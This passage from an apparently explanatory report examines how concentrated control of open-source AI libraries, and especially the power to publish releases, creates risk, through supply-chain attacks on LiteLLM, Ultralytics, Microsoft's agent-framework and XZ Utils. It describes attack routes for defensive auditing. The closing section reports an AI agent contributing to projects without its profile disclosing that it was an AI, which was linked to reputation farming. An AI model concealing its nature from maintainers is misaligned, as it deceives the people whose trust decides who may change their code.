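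Errors like these can hide a dominant host. Suppose the host's employees made 80 of a project's 100 commits and other companies' employees made 20. If the host's employees used personal email addresses for 64 of their commits, and the analyst drops every commit without a known employer, the host appears to have made 16 of the remaining 36, or 44 per cent instead of 80.

An analyst rarely needs to label everyone by hand. In Transformers, 21 developers made 80 per cent of the commits, so an analyst could have checked them all in three and a half hours. In PyTorch, 157 developers made that share, so checking them all would have taken longer, but checking the thirty most active would still catch the worst mistakes.

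Some contributions are hard to classify even when the employer is known. One developer interviewed by Osborne and colleagues used a work account for every contribution but regarded open source as a hobby and did not charge the time to the company. Under the researchers' rules, that work would count as the company's. People also change jobs without updating their GitHub profiles. The older documentation for the Linux Foundation's *Organization Contribution Index* describes counting every organisation an active contributor belongs to, which can make a project look more widely supported than it is.

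When the question is who funds a library, contractors should be counted with the company that pays them. Quansight was the second-largest contributor to PyTorch and counts as an outside company, but Meta was paying it to work on the library. One interviewee said an observer would probably take the two groups for one team. If Quansight's 5 per cent of company commits is added to Meta's 84 per cent, Meta paid for 89 per cent of them, and the effective number of companies falls from 1.4 to about 1.3.

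### Forty-three people, one company

PyTorch had an elephant factor of 1, even though its bus factor of 43 by the commit-share method looks very safe beside the many projects that score 1 or 2.

The 43 most active developers made half of PyTorch's commits. People outside Meta made about 22 per cent. Even if all of that outside work had come from the top 43, Meta employees in that group would still have made at least 28 per cent of all commits. Their share must have been much larger, since the outside work was spread over many people. A decision by Meta could have removed most of those 43 developers at once.

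The figure of 43 also covers six years of commits, so it may include people who had already left. TensorFlow's figure of 78 has the same weakness. Transformers depended both on a few people and on one company. Five people made half of its commits, and a company of about 120 employees made most of them.

An assessment should give both the number of people and the number of companies, such as "43 people, 1 company". Even if the company withdraws, its developers still know the code, and another company can hire them.

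### What the host can decide alone

Osborne and colleagues also interviewed ten developers who had contributed to the three projects while working for other companies. The developers thought the main difference from a foundation-run project was that the host could make decisions without consulting anyone.

Their clearest example was Hugging Face's decision to move text-generation-inference, its software for running language models on servers, from the permissive Apache licence to a more restrictive one. One interviewee's start-up joined a handful of other companies in forking the software and stopped contributing to any of Hugging Face's projects. Hugging Face returned to the Apache licence in 2024, but by then users had learned that the terms could change without a vote. A permissive licence keeps the versions already released free to use, but the host can still put stricter terms on later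 ones.

Hosts also control information. Interviewees said that Google discussed plans for TensorFlow internally, and one who had worked closely with a maintainer still couldn't see the roadmap for the whole library. Meta held regular private meetings with selected companies, and outsiders found it hard to contribute to chip makers' proposals that referred to unreleased products. A company that may one day have to maintain a fork needs to know why the code is built as it is, but some of the reasons were discussed in meetings it did not attend.

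The researchers wrote to 350 contributors, none of them from the host companies. The sample of ten interviewees is small, and only two of them had worked on Transformers. The account of the licence change comes mainly from one person whose business it affected. The legal facts are more certain. All three hosts owned their project's trademark, so a fork would have needed a new name.

### What a strong host provides

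A company can pay people to do work that few volunteers want, such as answering vulnerability reports, maintaining old versions and keeping the test machines running. It can also have someone on call when a serious flaw becomes public outside working hours. A library with ten contributors from ten companies would score very well on all three measures, but it might have nobody whose job includes any of this work.

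On PyTorch, for example, Meta let Quansight's engineers work on more than the features it wanted for itself. According to an interviewee, the engineers looked for the most important open problems and made sure someone solved them, checking in with project managers once or twice a week. Meta and Google also had commercial reasons to make their frameworks run well on other companies' chips, so users of that hardware benefited from work they hadn't paid for.

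How much the host needs the library also matters. Osborne and colleagues classed Transformers as critical to Hugging Face's business, but not PyTorch to Meta's or TensorFlow to Google's. That makes Hugging Face the least likely of the three to lose interest in its library, but may also give it the strongest reason to charge for its software. One interviewee thought start-ups were more likely than large companies to change a licence because they are under more pressure to earn revenue from their software.

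The study measured contributions, so it doesn't show whether a dominant host makes a library more secure. That would require comparing how quickly company-hosted and independent projects fix reported flaws. A high host share is best treated as a reason to find out what the host pays for and what would happen if it stopped paying.

### Agent frameworks in 2026

Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, provide newer figures for 15 frameworks for building AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with other software. They checked the email addresses and GitHub profiles of people who first contributed to each framework within 180 days of its creation, looking for signs that they belonged to the organisation behind it.

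On average, 15 per cent did. The figure was highest for Microsoft's Agent Framework (58 per cent of 80 early contributors) and Semantic Kernel (42 per cent of 210). It was 12 per cent for Google's Agent Development Kit, 5 per cent for OpenAI's Agents SDK and 1.2 per cent for LangChain, which had 569 early contributors.

These percentages count people, so they can't be compared with the commit shares for PyTorch or TensorFlow. Hugging Face employed 32 per cent of the Transformers developers in the 2022 data, and they made 91 per cent of the company commits. OpenAI's employees could likewise have written nearly all of its SDK while making up 5 per cent of the early contributors. LangChain's figure is even less informative about its position now, because the company didn't exist for part of the project's first 180 days.

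The study offers some evidence that a host brings steady work. By day 150, 69 per cent of Agent Framework's early contributors had contributed again, and Semantic Kernel reached 68 per cent within a year. LangChain settled at about 45 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how Microsoft organised the work. Employees come back because it is their job, and they will stop if the job changes. Microsoft later combined ideas from Semantic Kernel and AutoGen, another of its frameworks, in Agent Framework, and the researchers think this probably drew contributors away from Semantic Kernel.

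The researchers found 590 people who had contributed to frameworks from more than one organisation, and 82.5 per cent of them had contributed to LangChain. Many build products or other frameworks on top of LangChain, so they have their own reasons to keep it working. However, the researchers counted anyone who had proposed even one change as a contributor, and few of the 590 are likely to know LangChain well enough to run the project.

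### One company across several layers

Measures for a single repository also miss cases where one company hosts several libraries that the same product needs. Hugging Face now hosts a large part of the software that people use to run open models.

Its newest layer is llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers. Georgi Gerganov released it in March 2023 with a note, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), that it "was hacked in an evening". Popular applications such as Ollama, LM Studio and Jan now use it to run models. On 20 February 2026, Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026) announced that Gerganov and his team were joining the company, which already employed two other core contributors. The team was to keep control of technical decisions and receive long-term funding.

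Joining Hugging Face seems to have improved llama.cpp's finances. In *GGML and llama.cpp join Hugging Face* (2026), a maintainer expected that dealing with partner companies through a single channel would leave more time for technical work. The team has continued to publish, and announced version 1.0.0 on 13 November in ggml-org's *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (2026).

The move also joined two previously separate risks for anyone who depends on both libraries. Hugging Face hosts both Transformers and llama.cpp, and it runs the Hub, where people download models. The libraries are also becoming more integrated. In September, Hugging Face's *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* (2026) introduced support in Transformers for the compressed model files that llama.cpp uses.

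On 3 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). The US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report described in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). The sale has not closed, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nvidia still aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027. The terms include up to $1 billion in shares to encourage employees to stay, which would help keep knowledge of the code in the company.

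Huang promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds, and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. The interviews about PyTorch suggest why rivals may want more than a promise. An engineer who had worked on PyTorch for a hardware company said there was "always" competition between AMD and Nvidia, and that his team asked Meta to keep AMD's changes away from code that affected its own work. Meta could settle such disputes as a neutral party because it sold neither company's chips. If Nvidia owns Hugging Face, employees of AMD's main competitor will review the changes that AMD's engineers send to Transformers and llama.cpp. Users of AMD hardware can compare how long those changes and Nvidia's own wait for review.

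The purchase would barely affect any of the three measures for Transformers, because Hugging Face's developers would still work for one company and only its name would change. A useful inventory therefore groups libraries by their ultimate owner. For a product that uses Transformers, llama.cpp and the Hub, it would list all three under Hugging Face and note Nvidia as the prospective owner.

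## Who can publish a release, and what a stolen credential can do

Commit records show who wrote a library and, with some work, who paid for it, but not who can publish it. Ben left Shardline long ago, yet he could still upload a new version, and so could anyone who took over his account. Such an upload wouldn't change the bus factor or the company shares.

In March 2026 attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM. In October LiteLLM was compromised again, even though every release was supposed to involve two people. The publishing threshold therefore takes into account any power to bypass the rules, as well as the number of people the rules require. A project can work out its own threshold in an afternoon.

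### Listing everyone who can publish

The audit consists of five lists.

1. Registry accounts. List everyone who can upload to each place that users install from. A Python library may be on PyPI and also on one or two container registries, which distribute container images (ready-to-run bundles of a program and everything it needs). Each has its own accounts. On PyPI the project's public page shows their usernames.
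2. Repository administrators. Include the owners of the project's GitHub organisation, who can change the settings of every repository in it. Add anyone who can edit the files that control the release pipeline.
3. Tokens held by automated systems. Look in the pipeline's stored secrets, in bots and coding agents, and on developers' laptops. For each token, write down whose authority it carries, what it permits and when it expires. A token made from an owner's login may carry all of the owner's powers, even if the program using it only needs to propose changes.
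4. Approval rules. Check how many different people each rule really needs. GitHub can hold back a release until a reviewer approves it, but only one of the listed reviewers has to do so. Unless the project changes a setting, that can be the person who started the release.
5. People who can switch the rules off. Repository administrators and organisation owners usually can, and so can anyone holding a token with their powers.

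The fourth list often causes false confidence. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), written after the March attack, recommends GitHub's review step, which it describes as requiring a review "from your GitHub account". That step stops a thief who has only a token from the pipeline, but not one who has taken over the account.

### From the lists to a number

The next step is to list every route by which a new version could reach users and count the credentials each requires. The threshold is the lowest count. A password and its second factor count as one credential, because one person holds both and a stolen login token often works without either.

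Suppose Norrell, the start-up that pays for Shardline, sets up a pipeline in which one engineer starts each release and another approves it. Ben keeps his PyPI account, and Norrell's chief executive owns the GitHub organisation.

| Route | Credentials needed |
|---|---|
| Start a release in the pipeline and approve it | 2 |
| Upload directly from Ben's PyPI account | 1 |
| Upload with a token left over from the old pipeline | 1 |
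| Switch off the approval rule from the chief executive's GitHub account, then release | 1 |

The threshold is 1, even though Norrell could truthfully tell its customers that every release through its pipeline needs two people. Deleting the old token and removing Ben's rights would close two of the routes. But the PyPI project and the GitHub organisation must still have owners, so a threshold of 1 is common even among careful projects. Raising the threshold requires rules that no single owner can change.

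Until a project has such rules, a list of the credentials that can each publish a release on their own is more useful than the threshold. Two rarely used owner accounts protected by hardware keys are much safer than fifteen tokens spread across servers, though the threshold is 1 in both cases. Shardline's entry should read "1, by any of three credentials" and name all three. The threshold is the same whether an attacker steals a credential or, as in XZ Utils, receives it from a maintainer who wanted help.

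### March 2026: a token in the wrong place

LiteLLM's first compromise began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known flaws. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes how attackers breached Trivy on 19 March 2026 and went on to compromise a series of other projects. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline without pinning it to a fixed version, so the pipeline fetched whatever version was current.

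Trivy did not need LiteLLM's publishing credentials, but it could read them. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains that all steps of the pipeline shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for PyPI and the container registries. The malicious copy of Trivy ran during a routine scan and gave the attackers access to those credentials.

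On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They appear to have bypassed the project's pipeline and uploaded the files directly, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), and the company found no malicious code in its main branch. The two versions stole cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to remote machines, and the contents of environment variables, where programs often keep access keys. For LiteLLM's users, those access keys could include ones for several AI companies.

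A bug in the malware exposed it by crashing the computers it ran on, and without that bug the theft could easily have gone on for longer. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, researchers at the company FutureSearch traced a crash to the malware at 11:48 UTC. Callum McMahon reported the malware to PyPI. In *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*, Willison (2026) describes how McMahon used the AI model Claude to confirm that a fresh download contained the malicious file and to find out whom to contact.

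LiteLLM says the versions were online for about 40 minutes, but PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from the first upload until it blocked new installs by quarantining the package.

PyPI's figure of 152 minutes fits the other evidence much better than LiteLLM's figure of 40. PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and if LiteLLM were right, the malicious versions would already have been gone by then. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads during the attack. Over 40 minutes, that would be about 3,000 a minute, far above LiteLLM's normal rate of around 1,700. Over 152 minutes, it is about 780 a minute, or 46 per cent of normal, which is plausible because people who had pinned an older version would not have received the malicious ones. Anyone searching old logs should use the longer period, and LiteLLM's own advice covers everything installed up to 16:00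 UTC.

The attackers also tried to hide the public warning, a report on LiteLLM's GitHub page. At 12:44 UTC, according to Integrity360's timeline, they flooded the discussion with spam and used hijacked maintainer accounts to close the report as "not planned". If PyPI's timings are right, the malicious versions were still available for almost another half hour. A developer who looked up the problem in that time would have found a closed report and might have thought it was a false alarm.

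The people who can publish a library usually also control the page where users report problems with it, so an attacker who takes over one of their accounts could remove warnings there. Users can also report problems to registries and public security lists, which the project doesn't control. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM through its own reporting feature. Coopersmith (2026) alerted a widely read security mailing list in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, but only nearly nine hours after the quarantine.

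PyPI did not estimate how many people or organisations lost data. The download count is a poor guide because a single build server may reinstall its packages for every test, adding hundreds of downloads. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because it installs fixed versions. Investigators linked the attack to a group called TeamPCP. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Australian police had charged two alleged members by late October.

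LiteLLM's publishing authority was concentrated in its pipeline, where one token was enough to publish a release and every tool could read that token. The number of people working on the project had little to do with the theft, because a project with fifty maintainers and the same pipeline would have lost its token too.

### October 2026: two approvals and one owner

LiteLLM responded to the March attack by replacing its keys, separating the steps of its pipeline and adopting PyPI's Trusted Publishers. With Trusted Publishers, PyPI accepts uploads from a named pipeline, which receives a new token for each release. The token soon expires, so a thief has to use it almost at once.

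On 21 October that pipeline published a malicious version, LiteLLM 1.107.0. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that hackers had used stolen GitHub tokens both to push the release and to approve it. In its first account, on the day of the attack, LiteLLM also said the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". These reports made it sound as though the attacker had got past a two-person approval rule by stealing credentials from two people.

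The project's full account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), traces the attack to 27 May, when a configuration file containing a master key went into a public repository. The key gave access to LiteLLM's installation of an experimental platform for running coding agents. Staff noticed the mistake quickly, overwrote the commit and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, which still worked 136 days later.

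Someone had given the platform an unrestricted token from the GitHub organisation owner's login so that its agents could propose changes. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took this token, which gave them control of every repository in the organisation. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before a sensitive change, but not for changes made with this kind of token.

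With the owner's access, the attacker ran jobs in LiteLLM's internal repositories that collected the credentials stored there, including GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker then tried to redirect the release pipeline to a malicious copy of the code. That change needed reviewers' approval, which the attacker couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to switch off the requirement and made the change anyway.

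The last step was the release. Normally, an engineer started a release and an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approved it. To publish fixes more often, the company had relaxed this rule that week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it.

The relaxed rule did not change the publishing threshold. Two approvals were nominally required, but Jensen and Wang accept that the owner's token could have loosened or removed that requirement under either version of the rule, so the threshold was 1. LiteLLM's controls were not independent, since the same token could override them. Jensen and Wang believe the attacker used separate tokens because an ordinary-looking approval was less likely to attract attention.

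The rules still forced the attacker to switch off a restriction, an unusual change that GitHub records in the organisation's audit log. An immediate alert to several people whenever someone changes an approval rule might have given LiteLLM a chance to stop the release. Such an alert is easy to set up and useful even where the threshold stays at 1.

Trusted Publishers could not prevent this attack, because the attacker didn't need a PyPI token. The system had removed the weakness that the March attackers used, but it also let anyone who controlled the pipeline publish. The pipeline also signed the malicious release. In November LiteLLM began signing its releases without a stored key, so there is no signing key to steal, but an attacker who controlled the pipeline could presumably still obtain a valid signature.

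### The people who could remove it were asleep

The malicious release reached the registries at about 11:40 UTC, or 4:40 a.m. in California. LiteLLM found out shortly before 13:00. The PyPI version was frozen by 13:23, but the container images stayed up until 14:20 because the company first had to wake the people with access to that registry. Users of the images were exposed for about 2 hours and 40 minutes, almost an hour longer than PyPI users.

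An audit should therefore also record who can withdraw a release from each registry and when they can be reached. Having too few people with this access does direct harm. If the registry offers a role that can remove releases but not upload them, a project can reduce that harm without adding publishers. Otherwise, it needs a second publisher in a distant time zone.

The security company Wiz, quoted by Martin, counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service. Criminals use such logins to run AI models at the victim's expense. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach as of 26 October, but victims have little reason to announce one, so this is weak evidence of how many breaches occurred.

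Concentrated authority did more harm in October than in March. Failing to revoke the key was an ordinary mistake, but it led to a malicious release because the key gave access to an owner's token. If the agent platform had used a separate account that could only propose changes, a reviewer could have rejected whatever the attacker proposed. LiteLLM had several engineers and a director of security, so neither a shortage of staff nor a low bus factor explains what happened.

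LiteLLM responded by temporarily concentrating authority further. It removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account that it was confident the attacker had not reached, and made that account the owner. This was sensible in an emergency because it cut off every stolen login at once, but it also made the recovery depend on one person.

### Ultralytics: an attack without a stolen login

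Ultralytics makes a popular library for recognising objects in images. In December 2024 an outsider got malicious code into releases 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, where it mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. PyPI later published an analysis of the attack. The attacker submitted a proposed change to the repository, and a flaw in how the project's automation handled such proposals let them tamper with the build without having publishing rights or stealing a maintainer's login.

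The publishing threshold counts credentials, so it doesn't capture this kind of attack, in which the attacker needed only an ordinary GitHub account. A project could require five approvals for each release and still publish malicious code if an outsider can alter the files after review. The audit therefore also needs to check the pipeline for steps that outsiders can trigger or influence. PyPI recommends Zizmor, a free tool, for this, and LiteLLM added it after March.

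Two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, followed a few days later. This time the attacker used a PyPI token from an older way of publishing. The project no longer needed the token but had never revoked it, so the threshold stayed at 1 even after the project had moved to a safer method.

Concentration did not matter in the first pair of releases, because more maintainers or more employers would not have fixed the flaw in the automation unless one of them happened to spot it. It mattered in the second pair only in the limited sense that it did in LiteLLM's March attack, since one forgotten token was enough.

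### agent-framework: a large publisher

The name agent-framework gives no hint of an owner, but the package is Microsoft's. It is how Python developers install Microsoft Agent Framework.

On 17 November 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework to PyPI, 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC and 1.26.2 at 21:08. The versions stole credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud, automated build systems and other services. Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, reported that both were gone by about 21:30. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts their removal closer to 21:20, 45 minutes after the first upload.

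Far fewer people were exposed than in the LiteLLM attacks. Read gives the package's usual traffic as about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly four a minute. At that rate, there would have been about 200 downloads while the malicious versions were available. The attacker received at most 50 batches of stolen data. Even one batch can be serious if it comes from a build server, because that server may hold the credentials for publishing other software. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use keys stolen from one project's users to compromise the next project.

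The first clean-up did not keep the attacker out. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) describes how the attacker published 1.26.2 after the clean 1.26.0 had replaced the first malicious version. Deleting a bad release does not disable the credential used to publish it, as Ultralytics had found two years earlier. The safer order is to block all publishing, delete the release, and restore access only after replacing every credential that could have been involved.

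As of 22 November, Microsoft had not publicly explained how the attacker gained access, according to KBY Technologies. Read's evidence suggests that the attacker uploaded directly to PyPI. Someone had used a stolen PyPI token earlier in the year to compromise another Microsoft package, durabletask, but Read found no link between the incidents. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported on 1 December that Microsoft was advising users to rebuild affected systems and replace any credentials that might have leaked.

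Without an explanation from Microsoft, outsiders can't tell whether concentrated authority caused this attack. The evidence fits either a single stolen token or a hijacked administrator's account. Microsoft's size didn't prevent the attack, but it may have helped with the response, since the uploads began just after midday at the company's headquarters near Seattle, while both LiteLLM attacks began before dawn in California. Security companies that watch PyPI for malicious uploads may have helped as much.

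### What users can check for themselves

Users can complete only part of the audit. The usernames on PyPI and the files that define the release pipeline are usually public. A project's tokens, its approval settings and the full list of its organisation's owners are not, so anyone who depends heavily on a library has to ask its maintainers about them. Three questions cover most of the risk:

- Can any one account or token publish a release, or switch off the rules that prevent it?
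- Does any bot or coding agent hold a token with an owner's powers?
- Who can withdraw a bad release at four in the morning?

A maintainer who answers "yes, two owner accounts, both on hardware keys" has probably done the audit, but if the answer is that every release needs two approvals, the maintainer may not have considered the owners.

Users can also compare a new release with the repository. Read's team noticed that agent-framework 1.26.1 had no matching release on GitHub and that the main branch did not contain the malicious code. Microsoft normally published each release as two kinds of file, along with a matching version of the framework's core package. Version 1.26.1 came as a single file and still relied on the older core. A program can check for these differences before installing a release. For projects that use Trusted Publishers, PyPI offers signed records that show whether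 a release came through the usual pipeline.

These comparisons would probably have caught LiteLLM's March versions too, since the attackers uploaded them directly. They would have been much less useful against the October attack or the first two Ultralytics releases, because the projects' own pipelines published those malicious files. Waiting a few days before installing a new version would have avoided all four attacks, though it also delays security fixes.

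## How outsiders gain control by offering to help

An attacker can do months of useful work for a project and get a publishing credential from its tired maintainer in return, without having to steal one. Complaints from other users about delays can hurry the maintainer's decision. Hardware keys and short-lived tokens don't prevent this, because the attacker has permission to publish.

### XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024

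Lasse Collin designed the XZ compression format, with some help, between 2005 and 2008. He was still maintaining XZ Utils and its library, liblzma, in his spare time when a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a small patch on 29 October 2021. More patches followed, and *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes them as harmless even in hindsight.

On 22 April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining that a patch from Jia Tan was still waiting. Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's other patches. In May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised, said he had too little time, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

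The emails then became harsher. Kumar wrote on 7 June that Collin had lost interest and that nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy, then suggested Collin give up either the C or the Java version. By 29 June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

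The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the complainers' email addresses had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. The attacker probably invented these people. Collin thought he was disappointing several users, but he may have been dealing with a single person or team.

Jia Tan's control then grew in small steps.

| Date | What Jia Tan could do |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | Receive bug reports sent to the project's contact address |
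| 30 December 2022 | Merge changes without Collin |
| 18 March 2023 | Publish a release |
| 20 March 2023 | Receive reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service |
| 19 January 2024 | Edit the project's web page |

Jia Tan and XZ's other active maintainer made 96 per cent of all the project's commits, according to a student's post on a University of Calgary course site, so hardly anyone else was in a position to check Jia Tan's work. Anyone who counted active maintainers in 2023 would still have thought XZ was getting safer, because it had gone from one to two.

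On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan merged the backdoor, hidden in binary files supposedly for testing. The next day they published version 5.6.0 of XZ Utils. The release archive contained an altered build script that was not in the repository. When a Linux distribution built its package from the archive, the script extracted the hidden code and added it to liblzma. OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines, doesn't use liblzma, but several distributions had modified it to load another library that does. On those systems, the attacker could run commands without logging in.

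Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident. Remote logins on his Debian test systems were using too much processor time, and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors in liblzma. Freund (2024) reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 with the old one. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy. He alerted Debian privately on 28 March, 33 days after the release of version 5.6.0, and the public a day later.

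Few systems were at risk by then, because distributions test new versions before giving them to most users. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 had mostly reached test editions, such as the Fedora 40 beta. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the attacker had to move early because developers of the library that connected OpenSSH to liblzma were already removing that connection, a change they merged on 5 March. Rushing might explain the errors that Freund saw.

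Collin had also never given Jia Tan access to the project's main website or its own code server, only to what the project kept on GitHub, according to a statement under his username, Larhzu (2024). This gave him a trustworthy place to work from after GitHub suspended his account along with Jia Tan's. GitHub restored Collin's account on 2 April, and he published clean releases on 29 May. Two weeks after the discovery, nobody had identified Jia Tan, according to Fortune (2024), which thought a state was probably behind the operation.

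### event-stream, 2018

The person who took over event-stream needed much less patience. Dominic Tarr wrote this JavaScript package, which processes data as it arrives, but Wayne dates Tarr's last significant contribution to 2014. In 2018 a user called right9ctrl emailed Tarr to ask whether they could maintain it. "I gave it to him", Tarr wrote in a comment that eWeek quoted. According to Snyk, Tarr later confirmed that he no longer had any publishing rights.

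On 9 September 2018 right9ctrl released a version with a new dependency, flatmap-stream. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) explains that flatmap-stream contained encrypted code that did nothing unless the developers of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, were building their app. It then added code to the app that stole the keys of customers with more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash. Copay shipped several infected versions. npm learned of the problem on 26 November, 78 days after the release. A side effect had again exposed the attack. The malicious code used an outdated encryption function, which produced a warning that a developer investigated.

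In *statement on event-stream compromise*, Tarr (2018) pointed out that sharing publishing rights with contributors had long been normal on npm, and that "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package". Both points are fair, but he could have marked event-stream as unmaintained and invited right9ctrl to publish a fork under another name. Each user would then have had to decide whether to trust a stranger, a decision Tarr made for all of them by handing over the package.

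### Conditions that AI libraries share

Like XZ Utils and event-stream, many Python packages that AI products depend on have one maintainer and a large number of users who have never heard of them. AI repositories also often contain model weights and sample data, which are at least as hard for reviewers to read as XZ's test files were. However, XZ Utils and event-stream are not AI libraries, and the attackers who compromised LiteLLM and Ultralytics did not pose as helpful newcomers.

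Python users also lack the delay that did most to protect Linux users from the XZ backdoor. Linux distributions kept the backdoored versions in test editions for weeks, but a new PyPI release is available to everyone at once, as LiteLLM's malicious versions were.

Libraries with a host company are harder to take over this way because publishing rights usually come with a job. An outsider is unlikely to gain those rights for PyTorch just by offering to help. The small packages that PyTorch depends on are easier targets, as are new projects that grow faster than their maintainers can get to know contributors. OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, began as a weekend project in November 2025 and had more than 80,000 commits by late August 2026. Its maintainers told GitHub (2026) that a surge of proposed changes had made them rethink how they decide whom to trust.

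Groups of fake contributors have already approached AI projects. Shoffner's *Anatomy of a GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack Targeting MCP Repos* describes a polite 28-line proposal to add a step to the automation of Charlotte, a tool that lets AI models control a web browser. Shoffner traced related activity to at least 64 fake accounts and more than 250 repositories, and believes one organisation controlled them all. This is one maintainer's investigation, but automation is a plausible target, since the first Ultralytics attack also came through a project's automation.

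### How abandoned names change hands

Someone who wants an abandoned package's name can also ask the registry for it. Before PyPI had formal rules, silence from the owner could count as consent. A mailing-list proposal, *Create formal process for claiming 'abandoned' packages*, complained that an apparently unvetted person had gained control of the popular django-registration package this way.

The current rules come from a policy called PEP 541. Under PyPI's *Name Retention*, a project counts as abandoned only if all of these are true:

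- PyPI has tried to contact the owner at least three times over six weeks and had no reply.
- The project has had no release for twelve months.
- The owner has not been active on the project's home page.

A person who wants to continue the project must also show that they tried to reach the owner, that they have improved the code in their own fork, and that publishing the fork under a different name wouldn't work. PyPI can still refuse if it has other reservations, and it promises never to reassign a name against the wishes of an owner it can reach.

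These rules make a quick takeover difficult, but they can also delay a genuine repair. Suppose Ben publishes a Shardline release in January and then disappears, and Asha finds a serious flaw in March. PyPI will consider Ben unreachable within six weeks, but Shardline won't count as abandoned until the following January. A discussion titled *A case PEP 541 does not seem to cover* includes a proposal to promote an existing maintainer when a project's owners are unreachable. That wouldn't help Asha, who has no role on PyPI. Her best hope would be an exception from the working group that settles disputed cases.

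A patient attacker could meet most of the policy's conditions. Jia Tan, for example, could easily have produced an improved fork. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) includes the policy in its account of threats to PyPI but doesn't describe an attacker using it. But PyPI now has someone to examine the requests. *Dispatch from PyPI Land* (Maria, 2026) reports that the registry resolved about 500 of them in 2025 and cleared a sixteen-month backlog.

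An attacker can avoid all of this if the owner's email address uses an expired domain name. On 14 May 2022, someone registered the lapsed domain behind the account that owned ctx, a small Python package. They completed a password reset twelve and a half minutes later, then deleted the original releases and uploaded malicious ones. PyPI stopped the attack ten days later.

PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes how PyPI checks domains daily and stops trusting an email address once its domain is well into the expiry process. It had withdrawn trust from more than 1,800 addresses by August 2025. Accounts active since the start of 2024 must also use two-factor authentication, so the most exposed accounts are dormant ones, which often belong to the owners of abandoned packages. Owners who use a custom domain should add a second address at a major email provider.

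Sales are harder to detect because both sides cooperate. PyPI's check doesn't catch a domain that is transferred before it expires, and PEP 541 mostly concerns owners who can't or won't agree to a transfer, as a developer noted in *PEP 541 and friendly PyPI transfers* after a smooth handover. An owner can sell a package much as Tarr gave his away. In February 2024, a company called Funnull bought Polyfill's domain and GitHub account. More than 100,000 websites loaded Polyfill's JavaScript directly, and by June the domain was sending malicious code to some of their visitors.

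PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days*, which helps protect old versions from a new owner. The new owner can still publish a harmful new version, so users should check who owns a package before upgrading to its first release in a long time.

### What AI agents have done so far

In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself Kai Gritun emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database and works for the security company Socket. It offered to contribute and cited at least six changes that OpenClaw had merged. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reported that the agent's GitHub profile didn't reveal it was an AI and that its fixes were technically correct. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) called this "reputation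 farming". Socket warned that such a reputation could make later attacks possible, but the agent's known contributions were ordinary fixes.

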